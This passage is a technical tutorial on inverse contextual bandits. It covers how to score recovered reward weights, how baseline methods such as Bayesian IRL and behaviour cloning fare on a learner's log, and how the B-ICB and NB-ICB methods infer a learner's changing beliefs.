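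The guess's belief error depends on the learner. It is still 0.477 for a learner that knows θ∗ from the start, but about 0.39 for the three bandit learners and 0.238 for three artificial ones. One artificial learner switches from the uniform weights to θ∗ halfway through the log, another moves steadily from one to the other, and the third moves steadily to θ∗ and back. All three are on average halfway between the guess and θ∗, so the guess's error is half of 0.477. A belief error of 0.23 is therefore a clear improvement on guessing for the learner that knows θ∗ from the start, but almost no improvement for the one that switches.

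The belief error also ignores the learner's uncertainty, because it compares only the means of the beliefs. A method could score a perfect zero and still be wrong about how unsure the learner was. (The inversion error for internal gaps, from the previous section, has the same limitation.)

Kong and colleagues remove the scale by dividing each vector by its length before comparing them:

direction error = ‖ θ̂/‖θ̂‖₂ − θ∗/‖θ∗‖₂ ‖₂

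This measure is 0 for vectors that point the same way, √2 (about 1.41) for vectors at right angles, and 2 for opposite vectors. With 50 features, a random guess would also score roughly √2.

### Retraining the learner on the recovered rewards

OL-Fitness tests θ̂ by using it to reward a new learner. Xu and colleagues compute it in these steps:

1. Restart the learner's algorithm with no data, using the original settings and random seed.
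2. Offer it the same arms, with the same contexts, in the same order as in the log.
3. Whenever it takes an arm, give it the reward implied by θ̂ in place of the true one.
4. Update its estimate at the end of each batch, as the original learner did.
5. Count the steps on which it takes the arm recorded in the log.

With N batches of B steps each, the score is

OL-Fitness = (1/NB) Σ_n Σ_b 1[new choice = logged choice]

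where the indicator 1[·] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The calculation doesn't use θ∗ or the true rewards, so an observer could in principle run it on a real log. But the observer would need the learner's whole algorithm, including λ, the exploration constant α and the batch size. For a Thompson sampler, the observer would also need the original random draws. Without them, even a learner that received the true rewards would make different choices.

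Behaviour cloning has no OL-Fitness because it maps contexts straight to arms and produces no reward parameters for training a new learner. Xu and colleagues leave their cloning baseline, a linear classifier, out of this comparison. In one test they report how often the classifier reproduces the log's choices, but that number isn't comparable because the classifier was fitted to those same choices.

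Xu and colleagues also report a reference score for the original learner, which they call the oracle limit. For a batched LinUCB learner, it is 0.883 on synthetic data without reward noise and 0.891 on MovieLens film ratings. They don't explain how they computed it. A new learner with the same seed and the original rewards would repeat every choice and score 1, so they presumably used rewards based on the original learner's estimate of θ∗. If so, the oracle limit is the score expected of a method that knows θ∗ about as well as the learner did, and a method can beat it. Some settings of their own method score 0.886 on the noise-free synthetic data, although the difference is well within the variation between runs.

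Random choices among ten arms match the log 10% of the time, but the floor for the score is a little higher. The new learner receives no rewards until the first batch is over, so it repeats that batch exactly, whatever θ̂ is. With 20 batches, the first batch is 5% of the log, and the score would be about 0.145 if all the later choices matched only by chance.

### What a wrong scale does

Multiplying θ̂ by a positive constant c has no effect on BT-Fitness, since the arm with the highest ⟨x, θ̂⟩ also has the highest ⟨x, cθ̂⟩. It can change OL-Fitness, because the retrained learner takes the arm with the highest value of

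c⟨x, θ_t⟩ + α √(xᵀ Ψ_t⁻¹ x)

where θ_t is the estimate it would have formed from the unscaled rewards. Ridge estimates are proportional to the rewards, so the first term grows by a factor of c. The exploration bonus depends only on the contexts and stays the same. Dividing the whole expression by c shows that this learner behaves like one with unscaled rewards and an exploration constant of α/c. If θ̂ is too long, the retrained learner explores too little, and if θ̂ is too short, it explores too much.

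The sports and science articles from the first section illustrate the effect. As before, θ∗ = (0.6, 0.5), λ = 1 and α = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learner updates after every step, each showing yields exactly its expected reward, and ties go to sports. Both articles start with a score of 1, all of it bonus, so the learner shows sports. Sports then has an estimate of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.71, for a total of 1.01, so the learner shows it again. After the second showing, its score drops to 0.98, below science's 1, and the learner shows science. The table gives the first ten choices, with A for sports and B for science.

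| Recovered θ̂ | First ten choices | OL-Fitness | BT-Fitness | Reward error | Predictive regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | A A B A B A A B A A | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 5) | A A A A A A A A A A | 0.7 | 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| (0.06, 0.05) | A B A B A B A B A B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | A B B B A B B A B B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With (6, 5), showing the sports article once raises its score to 3.71, and the science article's score never catches up. With (0.06, 0.05), the bonus dominates and the learner alternates between the articles. This vector ranks the articles correctly but scores below 0.5, the score for choosing randomly between two arms. The last vector has the smallest reward error of the three wrong ones, but it is the only one that ranks the worse article first.

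The published results show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues' method, IBCB, needs a value for the learner's α, and they found that changing this value mostly changes the length of θ̂ and hardly affects its direction. On the MovieLens log, the results were:

| α assumed by the observer | OL-Fitness | BT-Fitness | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.829 | 0.884 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.192 |
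| 2 | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.192 |

The learner's actual α was 0.4, so OL-Fitness rose as the assumed α moved further from the true value. Tuning a method for OL-Fitness may therefore correct the length of θ̂ with a false assumption about the learner. An observer who also has to guess α for the retraining step cannot determine the length of θ̂ from the choices alone, because doubling both θ̂ and α leaves every choice unchanged.

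### Scores on new contexts

BT-Fitness compares the arms that the learner's final estimate and θ̂ each pick from new sets of options, after the learner has stopped updating and exploring. The learner's own score is 1 by definition. Behaviour cloning can also be scored, since the measure uses only a method's picks. The target is the learner's final policy, including its mistakes. If the learner ended up misranking some arms, θ∗ itself would score below 1, and a method that copied the mistakes could score higher.

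The average reward shows whether disagreements matter, but its level depends on what is on offer. In Xu and colleagues' MovieLens test, a simulator fitted to the ratings gives a reward of 1 only if the chosen film has the highest predicted rating of the ten on offer and that rating is high enough. Random picks would therefore average at most 0.1, and the LinUCB learner's final policy averaged 0.193. Xu and colleagues fitted three methods to that learner's whole log and a fourth, which was too slow for so much data, to a random 0.5% of it. All four averaged between 0.187 and 0.192, even though their BT-Fitness ranged from 0.767 to 0.884. The differences in reward are no larger than the variation between runs, so average reward can hardly separate the methods here. The test simulator was also fitted to later ratings than the one that trained the learner, so even a perfect copy of the training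 rewards might not get the highest average reward.

Predictive regret compares each pick with the best arm available. It requires θ∗, so Kong and colleagues compute it in simulation, using expected rewards without noise. They prove that it is at most twice the share of contexts on which θ̂ picks a suboptimal arm, provided θ∗ and all the contexts have length at most 1. A low regret doesn't guarantee a low error rate. A vector that picks the second-best arm half the time and the best arm otherwise has a regret of only 0.0005 per step if the two arms' expected rewards differ by 0.001. By comparison, picking at random in Kong and colleagues' largest setting, with 50 features and 200 arms, would give a regret of about 0.4 per step if every context has length 1.

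### High agreement with the wrong weights

Chance agreement is one divided by the number of arms, or 0.1 in Xu and colleagues' experiments. When one arm is usually best, a rule that ignores the contexts can do much better than chance. In the worked example, always showing sports matches 70% of the log. The share of the most common choice is therefore a fairer baseline when each arm is the same option at every step. Petriconi and colleagues also warn that high agreement with a learner that has settled on one arm is little evidence of the size of that arm's lead.

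Correlated features cause a different problem, because weight can move from one feature to another without changing any choices. The synthetic data that Xu and colleagues describe is an extreme case. Each arm has ten features with the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.05. The mean falls in steps of 0.4, from 1 for the first arm to −2.6 for the tenth. The true weights are all close to 0.1, so the first arm is practically always the best.

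A θ̂ with a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the other nine also picks the first arm practically every time, so it agrees with the true weights almost perfectly. Yet its reward error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for a vector of zeros, and its direction error is 1.17. Anyone using it to find out which features mattered would wrongly dismiss nine of the ten.

By the same arithmetic, almost any vector with a clearly positive total weight should agree with a competent learner nearly all the time. But BT-Fitness ranges from about 0.74 to 0.88 in Xu and colleagues' main results on this data, so the simulated arms probably overlapped more than the description suggests.

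KL distance is stricter than agreement because it compares probabilities. Suppose a learner takes two arms with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 correctly identify the more likely arm, and so do estimates of 0.99 and 0.01, but the KL distance is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.78 for the second.

The recovered weights can be wrong even when the KL distance is low. In one comparison, Hüyük and colleagues split the log of a Thompson sampler into ten equal parts and fitted Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (B-IRL), which assumes fixed reward parameters, to each part separately. The recovered weights were about as far from the truth as the uniform guess (belief error 0.407, against 0.395 for the guess), but they predicted the choices much better (KL distance 0.068, against 0.549), probably because most of their errors were in combinations of features that seldom decided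 a choice.

### Testing on a real log

Most of these measures require quantities known only in simulation, such as θ∗ or the learner's beliefs. The standard alternative in imitation learning is to hold back some of the choices, fit the method to the rest and count how many of the held-back choices it predicts.

Hüyük and colleagues consider it impossible to test predictions on held-out choices in real data when the learner's policy changes over time, because their methods infer the learner's beliefs from the whole sequence. Hiding a choice also hides which context the learner learned from at that step. For a LinUCB learner, the observer would have the wrong Ψ_t, and therefore the wrong exploration bonuses, at every later step. Holding back only the end of the log avoids this problem, but the observer then has to predict how the learner's estimates responded to rewards the observer never saw.

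A limited held-out test is possible for a batched learner. Its policy is fixed within a batch, and no later choice in the log depends on the last batch, so the observer can hold out some of the last batch's choices without damaging the rest of the reconstruction. Such a test covers only the learner's last policy.

Kong and colleagues offer a partial solution for logs from learners that update at every step. They divide the log into equal periods, fit a simple model of the choices to 80% of each period and test it on the remaining 20%. Over 20 simulated runs, accuracy was about 0.10 higher in the last 30% of periods than in the first 30%. The approach relies on the policy changing little within a period. It also measures only how predictable the learner was, so a learner stuck on a mediocre arm would score highly.

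In a second test, they trained a model on the last 30% of the log and measured its agreement with the learner in windows across the whole log. Agreement was 0.21 higher in late windows than in early ones. This is weaker evidence that the learner had settled, because the late windows overlap with the model's training data.

### Which measures to report

The belief error matters most in an audit of what a decision-maker valued. The observer can estimate it by running simulated learners on the real contexts, which preserves the correlations between features. Hüyük and colleagues did this with transplant records. Agreement scores are a poor substitute because they can be high even when the weights are wrong.

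Someone building a new recommender should report predictive regret from simulations, and average reward from a live trial if one is possible. BT-Fitness is better if the new system is meant to behave like the old one. Reward error is the right measure for predicting click rates, and it should be reported with an explanation of what fixed the scale.

OL-Fitness suits claims about the whole course of learning, such as the claim that the recovered rewards would have led the same learner through the same sequence of choices. A paper that reports it should also give the α used for retraining and, in simulations, the direction error, so readers can tell a wrong scale from wrong relative weights.

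## Baselines that treat the learner as a fixed expert

A method that models learning is worth its extra assumptions only if it beats simpler methods, so the observer should fit those first. The usual ones are Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (B-IRL), behaviour cloning, and versions of B-IRL that cut the log into pieces. They all assume that the learner's values stayed fixed, either throughout the log or within each piece. (Hüyük and colleagues also compare against T-REX and inverse soft policy improvement, which assume that the learner improves.)

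### B-IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat an expert's choices as evidence that updates a prior over reward functions. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise its reward and is not exploring, and that its policy does not change with time or experience. The expert may still make mistakes, and one expert in their experiments was a reinforcement learning agent trained only to a near-optimal policy. A learner's log breaks both assumptions, because a learner explores and its policy changes as it trains.

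For a contextual bandit, the model gives the probability of choosing arm a as

P(a | X_t, θ) = exp(β⟨x_a, θ⟩) / Σ_c exp(β⟨x_c, θ⟩)

where the sum runs over all the arms on offer. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule of the first section, also called a softmax, and 1/β is its *temperature*. The likelihood of the whole log is the product of these probabilities over all T steps. Multiplying them with the same θ at every step is where the assumption of a fixed expert enters.

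The observer also needs a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most of them are probably close to zero. A Laplace prior on feature weights suits an observer who expects only a few features to matter.

The posterior has no simple formula, so the observer draws samples from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

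1. Start from any θ.
2. Propose a new vector θ′ by adding a little Gaussian noise to θ.
3. Divide the prior times the likelihood at θ′ by the same product at θ.
4. Move to θ′ if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, or stay at θ.
5. Repeat from step 2, discard the early samples (the burn-in) and average the rest.

Suppose a learner with settled views chooses between the sports and science articles 60 times, taking sports 53 times and science 7 times. With β = 20 and a flat prior, only the gap between the two weights matters. Moving from a gap of 0.10 to one of 0.08 multiplies the likelihood by 0.54, so the sampler accepts that proposal 54% of the time, and it always accepts the reverse move. Over many steps, it spends most of its time near the best-fitting gap, which is 0.101.

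Hüyük and colleagues discard 10,000 burn-in iterations, then keep every tenth of the next 10,000, which gives 1,000 samples. Each proposal adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight. Even if the sampler accepted every proposal, 10,000 steps would typically move a weight by only about 0.5. That is far enough for their small weights but might not be if the features were in other units. Xu and colleagues use the same number of iterations on their synthetic data and half as many on the MovieLens ratings, although the number of weights rises from 10 to 50. Running the sampler from several starting points would show whether it has converged.

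Averaging the posterior samples minimises the expected squared error. Hüyük and colleagues report absolute error, and the posterior median of each weight would minimise its expected value, though the mean and median are close when the posterior is symmetric.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, B-IRL takes a lot of computation because the observer must work out the best long-term plan for each proposed reward function. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler with much simpler calculations at each step. A bandit observer doesn't need to plan ahead, since a choice doesn't affect later contexts and an arm's value is just its immediate reward. B-IRL then becomes a Bayesian version of logit regression, a standard model of choice in economics. Its log-likelihood has no separate local peaks, so the observer can check the sampler against an ordinary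 optimiser.

### How exploration biases the pooled fit

Now suppose the log also contains 40 earlier choices, made while the learner was still exploring. The table shows the best-fitting gap for three versions of the log, again with β = 20. The true gap is 0.1.

| Early choices (sports / science) | Whole log (sports / science) | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 / 7 | 0.101 |
| 20 / 20 | 73 / 27 | 0.050 |
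| 10 / 30 | 63 / 37 | 0.027 |

An even split between the articles in the early part halves the estimate, because B-IRL can account for those choices only by treating the learner as nearly indifferent between the articles. The extra data also make the wrong estimate look more certain. The standard error falls from 0.020 for the 60 late choices to 0.011 for the 100 choices in the second row, where the estimate is more than four standard errors below the true value.

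In the third row, a few unlucky clicks at the start led the learner to favour science for a while. Those early choices pull the estimate most of the way to indifference, and a longer run of them would reverse the ranking. A LinUCB learner can cause a similar error without any bad luck, because B-IRL treats choices driven by the exploration bonus as preferences. With many features, the bias can therefore change the direction of the estimate as well as its length.

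Late in the log, once a LinUCB learner's estimate has settled and its bonuses are negligible, a single vector explains every choice. The softmax likelihood of these late choices keeps rising as that vector gets longer, so for them only the prior limits its length. The length of a B-IRL estimate from the whole log therefore depends on β, the prior and the number of early choices that contradict the vector, which makes it a poor measure of the size of the rewards.

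### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning skips the rewards and trains a classifier to predict the chosen arm. Xu and colleagues use a linear support vector classifier from the scikit-learn library, with up to 1,000,000 iterations so that it converges. In the most obvious set-up, the observer joins the contexts of all the arms into one long vector z_t and fits a separate score w_a·z_t + c_a for each arm. The library's default settings choose the weights that minimise

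½‖w_a‖² + C Σ_t max(0, 1 − y_t(w_a·z_t + c_a))²

where y_t is 1 if the learner took arm a at step t and −1 otherwise. The sum penalises any choice that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the constant C sets how much these penalties count against large weights. On new contexts, the classifier picks the arm with the highest score.

The result is a policy without reward parameters. Each arm has its own weights on the features of all the arms, so the weights don't combine into one estimate of θ∗. With ten arms and 50 features per arm, the policy would have 5,000 weights, while the reward model has 50.

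If the same contexts recur, this classifier predicts the majority choice. With a weak penalty on the weights, its score for sports settles at the share of sports choices minus the share of science choices, which is 0.77 for the 60 late choices and 0.46 once 20 early choices of each article are added. The classifier picks sports either way, so including early exploration makes it less confident but no less accurate. It fails when the learner starts to favor a different article late in the log. For example, if the learner discovered that sports was better only in the last third of the log, the classifier would still recommend science.

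Xu and colleagues argue that contradictory choices damage cloning more than they damage methods that estimate rewards. They tested this by repeating the contexts of early batches in later ones, so that the learner faced the same options again with different estimates. The classifier got slightly worse at matching the learner's final policy, but the drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

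An observer can also train a support vector machine on the differences between the chosen arm's context and each rejected arm's context, using one weight vector for all the arms. This weight vector estimates the direction of θ∗, but its length is arbitrary. Cloning could then be compared with other methods on direction error too.

### Cutting the log into pieces

The simplest way to let the values change is *M-fold IRL*, which divides the log into M equal intervals and runs B-IRL separately on each. This is ordinary B-IRL when M = 1, and when M = T each fit uses a single choice, which cannot determine eight weights. Hüyük and colleagues try 5, 10 and T intervals on simulated logs of 500 choices.

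More intervals follow the changes more closely, but each estimate gets noisier. Suppose that one weight drifts steadily by a total of D over the log, and that a single fit to the whole log would estimate its average value with standard error s. Each of M separate fits has to cover a drift of only D/M, but has only 1/M of the data. The expected squared error is then roughly

D²/(12M²) + M s²

where the first term comes from the drift within an interval and the second from noise. With s = 0.03, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is:

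| Number of intervals M | Total drift 0.1 | Total drift 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.042** | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.053 | **0.065** |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.096 |

Splitting the log increases the error if the weight changes little. The best number of intervals is about (D²/6s²)^(1/3), so a log eight times as long, with the same total drift, justifies only twice as many intervals. The fits are noisy partly because M-fold IRL estimates each interval's weight separately, without using the fact that the learner's estimate is nearly the same at the end of one interval as at the start of the next.

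*Change-point IRL* (CP-IRL) also fits each interval separately, but it learns where to divide the log by searching for the cuts and weights that together make the log most likely. Hüyük and colleagues allow a cut only after every tenth choice. A log of 500 choices then has 50 blocks and 1,275 possible intervals, and the method searches for the best sequence of these intervals.

Fitting each segment of the log separately works well when the rewards change abruptly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), an agent on a 48 × 48 grid chases a reward that moves to a random square each time the agent collects it. The reward moved 48 times in 2,022 actions, so each segment had about 42 actions. Fitting the segments separately recovered every reward location, and the recovered rewards predicted 94% of the actions. But this agent was not learning. It always headed for the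 current reward, and a few dozen moves toward a square are enough to locate it.

Hüyük and colleagues simulated a similar jump in medicine. Over 2,500 decisions, clinicians chose by waiting time alone in the first and last thirds and by a score for the severity of liver disease in the middle third. Splitting the log into five or ten intervals gave better estimates than a single fit, and learned cuts did better than equal ones. On the shorter logs from seven simulated agents, however, every form of splitting gave worse estimates than a single fit, even for the agent that switched abruptly halfway through. That agent's change was much smaller than the clinicians' and there was less data, so the result fits the calculation above.

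Splitting the log also fails to account for the exploration bonus. In the sports-and-science example of the first section, the learner showed science early although its estimate favoured sports. A separate fit to many such choices would indicate a preference for science, and the next fit would indicate a preference for sports. CP-IRL might place a cut between them, and an auditor would then wrongly conclude that the learner's preference had changed.

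A batched learner's policy is fixed within each batch, so the natural places to split its log are between batches. The logs of Xu and colleagues have 20 batches of 1,000 choices each, enough to fit every batch separately, but their comparison doesn't include this baseline.

### A floor and a ceiling

A method should at least beat the uniform guess of the previous section, which ignores the log. The accuracy of that guess depends on the true weights. In the synthetic data of Xu and colleagues, the true weights are all close to 0.1, so guessing 1/10 for each would give a direction error of only about 0.1 and would probably pick the best arm almost every time. They don't report this baseline, so their synthetic results can't show that any method learned more from the log than that all the features count about equally.

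A learner that sees the rewards sets an approximate upper limit on performance, as in the oracle limit of Xu and colleagues. For reward error, the equivalent limit is the distance between the learner's final ridge estimate and θ∗, which takes one line of code to compute in a simulation. Hüyük and colleagues don't report this distance, so readers cannot tell how much of a method's error comes from not seeing the rewards and how much comes from the learner's own error in estimating θ∗. The limit is only approximate because an observer with a good prior could do better than the learner did.

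### What makes a baseline fair

Every method should get the same data. Xu and colleagues trained most methods on all 20,000 logged choices, but gave B-ICB, the slow parametric method of Hüyük and colleagues, only 200 choices from the synthetic log and 100 from the MovieLens log, where it had to estimate 50 weights. B-ICB also assumes that the learner learned only from the choices in the sample, so sampling makes it greatly overestimate the learner's uncertainty. A fairer test would use logs short enough to run every method on all the data.

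Both methods should also be given the same information about the learner. Hüyük and colleagues ran B-ICB with β = 20 and a noise level of 0.10, the true values for their simulated Thompson sampler. B-IRL should be given the true β in that test, and a second test should run both methods with guessed values. Neither paper's list of B-IRL settings includes the temperature.

With a flat prior, doubling β exactly halves the estimate. The temperature therefore needs tuning, or a baseline could lose on reward error or OL-Fitness only because its estimate has the wrong length. In the log with 20 early choices of each article, lowering β from 20 to 10 would raise the estimated gap from 0.050 to 0.099. The observer cannot tune β for length on the log itself, but can do so on simulated learners with the same contexts and known rewards.

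Finally, each baseline should have a version trained only on late data. In the example, this recovers the gap almost exactly from 60 choices, without any model of learning. Kong and colleagues turn this approach into a method, but the other two comparisons leave it out. Xu and colleagues shorten the log only by dropping the second half, and the first half is harder for a method that assumes a fixed expert. Hüyük and colleagues fit B-IRL to the last fifth and the last tenth of each log as part of M-fold IRL, but report only the average error over all the intervals. If a method beats B-IRL on the whole log but not on the late part, its advantage may come only from giving less weight to the early choices.

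## Sampling the learner's beliefs: Bayesian inverse contextual bandits

A learner updates its beliefs using the rewards it receives, but the baselines leave those rewards out. *Bayesian inverse contextual bandits* (B-ICB), the first of two methods by Hüyük and colleagues, includes them as unknown variables. It samples plausible values for the missing rewards, computes what the learner would have believed after receiving them, and favours values that fit the learner's later choices.

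In a laboratory task where the rewards are recorded, as in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, a few parameters of the learning model determine everything the subject believed. Inference in B-ICB is a much larger problem because it has an additional unknown for every step of the log.

### The model of the learner

At step t, the learner's belief about θ∗ is a normal distribution with mean θ_t and covariance Σ_t. When it takes an arm with context x and receives reward r, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

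Σ_{t+1} = (Σ_t⁻¹ + x xᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

θ_{t+1} = Σ_{t+1} (Σ_t⁻¹ θ_t + r x/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the reward noise. If the initial belief has mean θ_1 = 0 and covariance Σ_1 = (σ²/λ)I, then θ_t equals the ridge estimate from the first section, and Σ_t equals σ²Ψ_t⁻¹. B-ICB instead estimates θ_1 and Σ_1 from the log, so the learner can start with opinions, as a clinician would.

The learner draws a vector θ̃_t from its belief, as in Thompson sampling. It then chooses an arm by the same softmax rule as in B-IRL, with θ̃_t in place of the fixed θ.

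A very large β gives ordinary Thompson sampling. With a moderate β, every choice has nonzero probability under every vector, so one odd choice can't rule a vector out.

The joint distribution of all these quantities is a product:

P(θ∗, θ_1, Σ_1) × Π_t P(X_t) · P(θ̃_t | θ_t, Σ_t) · P(a_t | X_t, θ̃_t) · P(r_t | θ∗, X_t, a_t)

The first factor is the observer's prior. The product contains the probabilities of the contexts, the sampled vector, the choice and the reward. The contexts don't depend on the learner, so their factor is constant. The first belief, the logged choices and the rewards determine the later beliefs, so the later beliefs aren't separate unknowns.

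θ∗ appears inside the product only in the factor for the reward. It can affect a choice only indirectly, by changing earlier rewards, which change the belief from which the learner draws θ̃_t. B-ICB therefore infers θ∗ from the way the learner's beliefs move. In B-IRL, by contrast, θ∗ enters the probability of every choice directly.

### One pass of the algorithm

The algorithm resembles expectation–maximisation, a standard approach to missing data that alternates between filling in the gaps and re-estimating the parameters. It starts from a guess at θ∗ and the first belief, and each pass goes as follows:

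1. Draw all the missing rewards, given the current θ∗, first belief and sampled vectors.
2. Recompute the learner's belief at every step from those rewards.
3. Draw a new θ̃_t for every step, using the new beliefs and the logged choices.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, discard the early rounds and keep the rest.
5. Move θ∗ and the first belief a little in the direction that makes the kept samples more probable on average.

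Hüyük and colleagues discard 1,000 rounds and keep 1,000 in each pass, and they run 100 passes.

Suppose there is only one weight, and we want to draw the missing reward r_1. The first belief is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and the arm the learner took at step 1 has context 1. The current guess at θ∗ is 1, and the current sampled parameter for step 2 is 0.6.

The assumed environment implies that r_1 has mean 1 and variance 1. The later behaviour provides separate evidence. After receiving r_1, the learner's belief would have variance 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and mean 0.5·r_1. A draw of 0.6 from that belief points to a reward of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, with variance 0.5/0.5² = 2. Weighting the two by their precision gives

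variance = 1/(1/1 + 1/2) = 0.667

mean = 0.667 × (1/1 + 1.2/2) = 1.067

The algorithm draws r_1 from a normal distribution with this mean and variance. Changing either input changes the answer:

| Guess at θ∗ | Later sampled parameter | Mean of the missing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.067 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.267 |

The weight of the later behaviour depends on the learner's initial belief. If that belief had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, a single reward would hardly change it, and the later draw would have only about 1% of the environment's weight. The log of a learner that starts out this certain contains little evidence about θ∗.

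It also depends on where the reward falls in the log. If the same learner made 500 choices, all with context 1, and the other rewards were held fixed, the later draws together would have 5.8 times the environment's weight in determining the first reward and 0.69 times its weight in determining the 250th. The last reward can't affect any logged choice, so the algorithm draws it from the environment alone.

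**Drawing a sampled vector.** Continuing the example, suppose the algorithm drew r_1 = 1.067, so the belief at step 2 has mean 0.533 and variance 0.5. At step 2 the learner chose an arm with context 1 over an arm with context 0. The sampler draws a proposal from the belief, say 0.2, to replace the current θ̃_2 of 0.6. With β = 2, the logged choice has probability 0.60 under the proposed value and 0.77 under the current one, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the proposal with probability 0.60/0.77 = 0.78. The belief's density cancels from the ratio because the sampler drew the proposal from it.

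This step is worth checking when reimplementing the method. Hüyük and colleagues describe it as one iteration of Metropolis–Hastings, but their pseudocode compares two fresh draws from the belief instead of comparing a proposal with the current value. As a result, the logged choice has too little influence on the sample. Suppose the belief gives two values equal probability, and the logged choice has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. The sampler should return the first value 75% of the time, but the printed procedure returns it 67% of the time. If the choice were impossible under the second value, the sampler should always return the first, but the printed procedure would still return the second in a quarter of draws.

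**Updating θ∗.** Apart from the observer's prior, θ∗ affects only the reward terms, so its gradient is

Σ_t x_t (r_t − ⟨x_t, θ∗⟩)/σ²

averaged over the samples, where x_t is the context of the chosen arm. This is the gradient of an ordinary least-squares fit to the filled-in rewards. In the example, the first reward contributes 1.067 − 1 = 0.067 on average and the second contributes nothing, so the estimate rises slightly. If the later parameter stayed at 0.6, repeated passes would take the estimate to 1.2, where the environment and the behaviour agree.

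The approach is slow because the filled-in rewards depend partly on the current guess. Even if each pass jumped straight to the least-squares answer, it would close only a sixth of the remaining gap. The algorithm takes smaller steps, using the optimiser RMSprop, which rescales each gradient so that a step is about as large as the learning rate. With a rate of 0.001 and 100 passes, a weight can move by roughly 0.1 in total. That was probably enough in the simulations of Hüyük and colleagues, where even the uniform guess is off by only 0.06 per weight on average. With larger weights, the result would depend on the starting point, so an observer should continue until the estimates stop changing.

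The gradient for the first belief comes from the sampled vectors and moves θ_1 and Σ_1 towards values that make those vectors more probable.

The algorithm outputs one estimate of θ∗ and a set of possible belief trajectories. The spread of the trajectories understates the uncertainty, because the algorithm samples them as if its estimates of θ∗ and the initial belief were exact. An auditor who needs error bars could put a prior on both quantities and sample them along with the trajectories.

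### What the observer has to assume

B-ICB needs values for the noise σ and the softmax constant β. The choices can't determine both, because doubling σ, θ∗, and the mean and standard deviations of the first belief while halving β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The assumed values therefore set the scale of the inferred weights. The product of σ and β does affect the choices, so a wrong product also changes how quickly the learner appears to learn and how much of its inconsistency appears to come from uncertainty. The true values are known in a simulation, but not for a group of surgeons.

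The method also assumes that rewards are linear in the features. Hüyük and colleagues defend this assumption for organ allocation because the official scores are weighted sums of patient features, some on a logarithmic scale.

The method's strongest assumption is probably that the learner updates by Bayes' rule, chooses by Thompson sampling, and learned only from what is in the log. Petriconi and colleagues call this kind of set-up white-box because it assumes the observer knows the learner's decision mechanism exactly. Hüyük and colleagues note that an observer could substitute a UCB learner or a more general update. But the exact formula for drawing the rewards relies on normal distributions throughout, so most substitutes would require a slower sampler.

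### Why the cost grows with the log

In a longer log, each sampled vector depends on all the rewards before it, so the missing rewards are correlated and the algorithm has to sample them jointly. Their joint distribution is normal with a T × T covariance matrix. Inverting it in the standard way takes time proportional to T³, so this step takes 64,000 times as long for a log of 20,000 choices as for a log of 500. The matrix depends on the contexts and the first belief, which stay fixed within a pass, so the algorithm needs to invert it only once per pass.

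Step 3 also requires one Metropolis–Hastings update per logged choice in every round. For 500 choices, 2,000 rounds and 100 passes, that is 100 million updates.

A Kalman smoother could draw the same rewards in time proportional to T instead of T³. This is possible because, given the contexts and the first belief, the rewards change only the learner's mean from one step to the next, and the mean has one entry per feature. The Metropolis–Hastings updates would remain, but their number also grows only in proportion to T.

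### NB-ICB: a random walk in place of a learning rule

The second method, nonparametric Bayesian ICB (NB-ICB), makes no assumption about how the learner learns. The belief at step t is a normal distribution whose mean θ_t can move but whose covariance Σ_P never changes. The mean follows a random walk:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + δ_t, with δ_t drawn from N(0, Σ_B)

This model has no rewards, so the algorithm only alternates between two sampling steps, with no gradient step or outer loop. First it draws the whole path of means given the sampled vectors, from a normal distribution with a known formula. Then it draws each sampled vector given the path and the logged choice, as in B-ICB. Hüyük and colleagues run 20,000 rounds, discard the first half and keep every tenth round of the rest.

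The two covariances control how smooth the path is. Hüyük and colleagues set the standard deviation of each weight to 0.022 within a belief and 0.007 for one step of the walk. With these values, the mean at any interior step is centred on a weighted average in which the two neighbouring means together count for 95% and that step's own sampled vector for 5%. Neighbouring estimates therefore share evidence, which M-fold IRL does not allow.

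Under the random walk, a 0.1 jump in a weight between consecutive choices is 14 standard deviations, which is practically impossible. The same change over 50 choices is only two standard deviations. NB-ICB will therefore tend to spread a sudden change over dozens of choices, though it still did about as well as change-point IRL on the simulated switch of allocation policy from the previous section. The walk also starts at zero, which pulls the estimates for roughly the first hundred choices towards no preferences.

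Because NB-ICB drops the rewards, it doesn't estimate θ∗. It returns the trajectory of the learner's beliefs, and its last estimate describes the learner's final beliefs, including any mistakes. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that the θ∗ from B-ICB could form the basis of a new guideline that improves on past practice, because it estimates what the decision-makers were moving towards. NB-ICB can't support that use. It also can't represent a learner that becomes more certain with experience, because Σ_P is fixed. It would probably have to fit a Thompson sampler's erratic early choices with smaller weights or a wandering belief trajectory.

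In return, the observer no longer needs to know σ or the learning rule. Hüyük and colleagues also say that the method does not restrict the reward to a particular form, such as a linear one. That is true of the random walk, but the softmax still needs a formula that turns features and weights into a score, and their experiments use a linear one.

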